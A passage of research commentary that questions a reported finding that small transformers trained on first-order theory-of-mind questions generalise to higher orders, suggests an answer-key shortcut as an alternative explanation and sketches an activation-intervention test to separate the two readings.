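Wang and Wang (2025) report evidence for the opposite view in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*. They trained small transformers only on first-order questions about characters who leave a room one by one, then tested them on second- and third-order questions. With three containers, where guessing scores 33%, their main networks scored 56% to 79% on second-order questions and 46% to 69% on third-order ones. Wang and Wang conclude that the networks generalise spontaneously to higher orders.

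Their answer key allows a simpler explanation. If Anna was still in the room when Ben left, the answer to what Anna thinks Ben thinks is Ben's own belief. Otherwise it is Anna's own belief. A network that has learned only first-order beliefs can therefore do well by ignoring one of the names. In the simplest setting, Anna was there when Ben left in a third of the possible pairs. If the questions sample pairs evenly, always answering with Anna's own belief is right for the other two thirds and, by coincidence, for a third of the rest, or 78% in total. The network scored 79%. In the five other settings with three containers, this shortcut would score 73% to 84%, higher than the networks did. The largest network, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored above 80%, and the shortcut can't fully explain that result in the settings where the shortcut would score lower.

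An intervention could help decide between the readings. A researcher would first find the change in activations at the query position that turns a question about Ben's belief into one about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. They would then apply the corresponding change for Carol to the two-level question, using a story in which the three-level question has a different answer from every shorter chain. If the model then gave what Carol thinks Anna thinks Ben thinks, it would be reusing one operation. If the change worked only on first-order questions, but directions found separately at depth three controlled the answer there, the model would have a selector for each level, and a probe built for two levels would have to be retrained for three.
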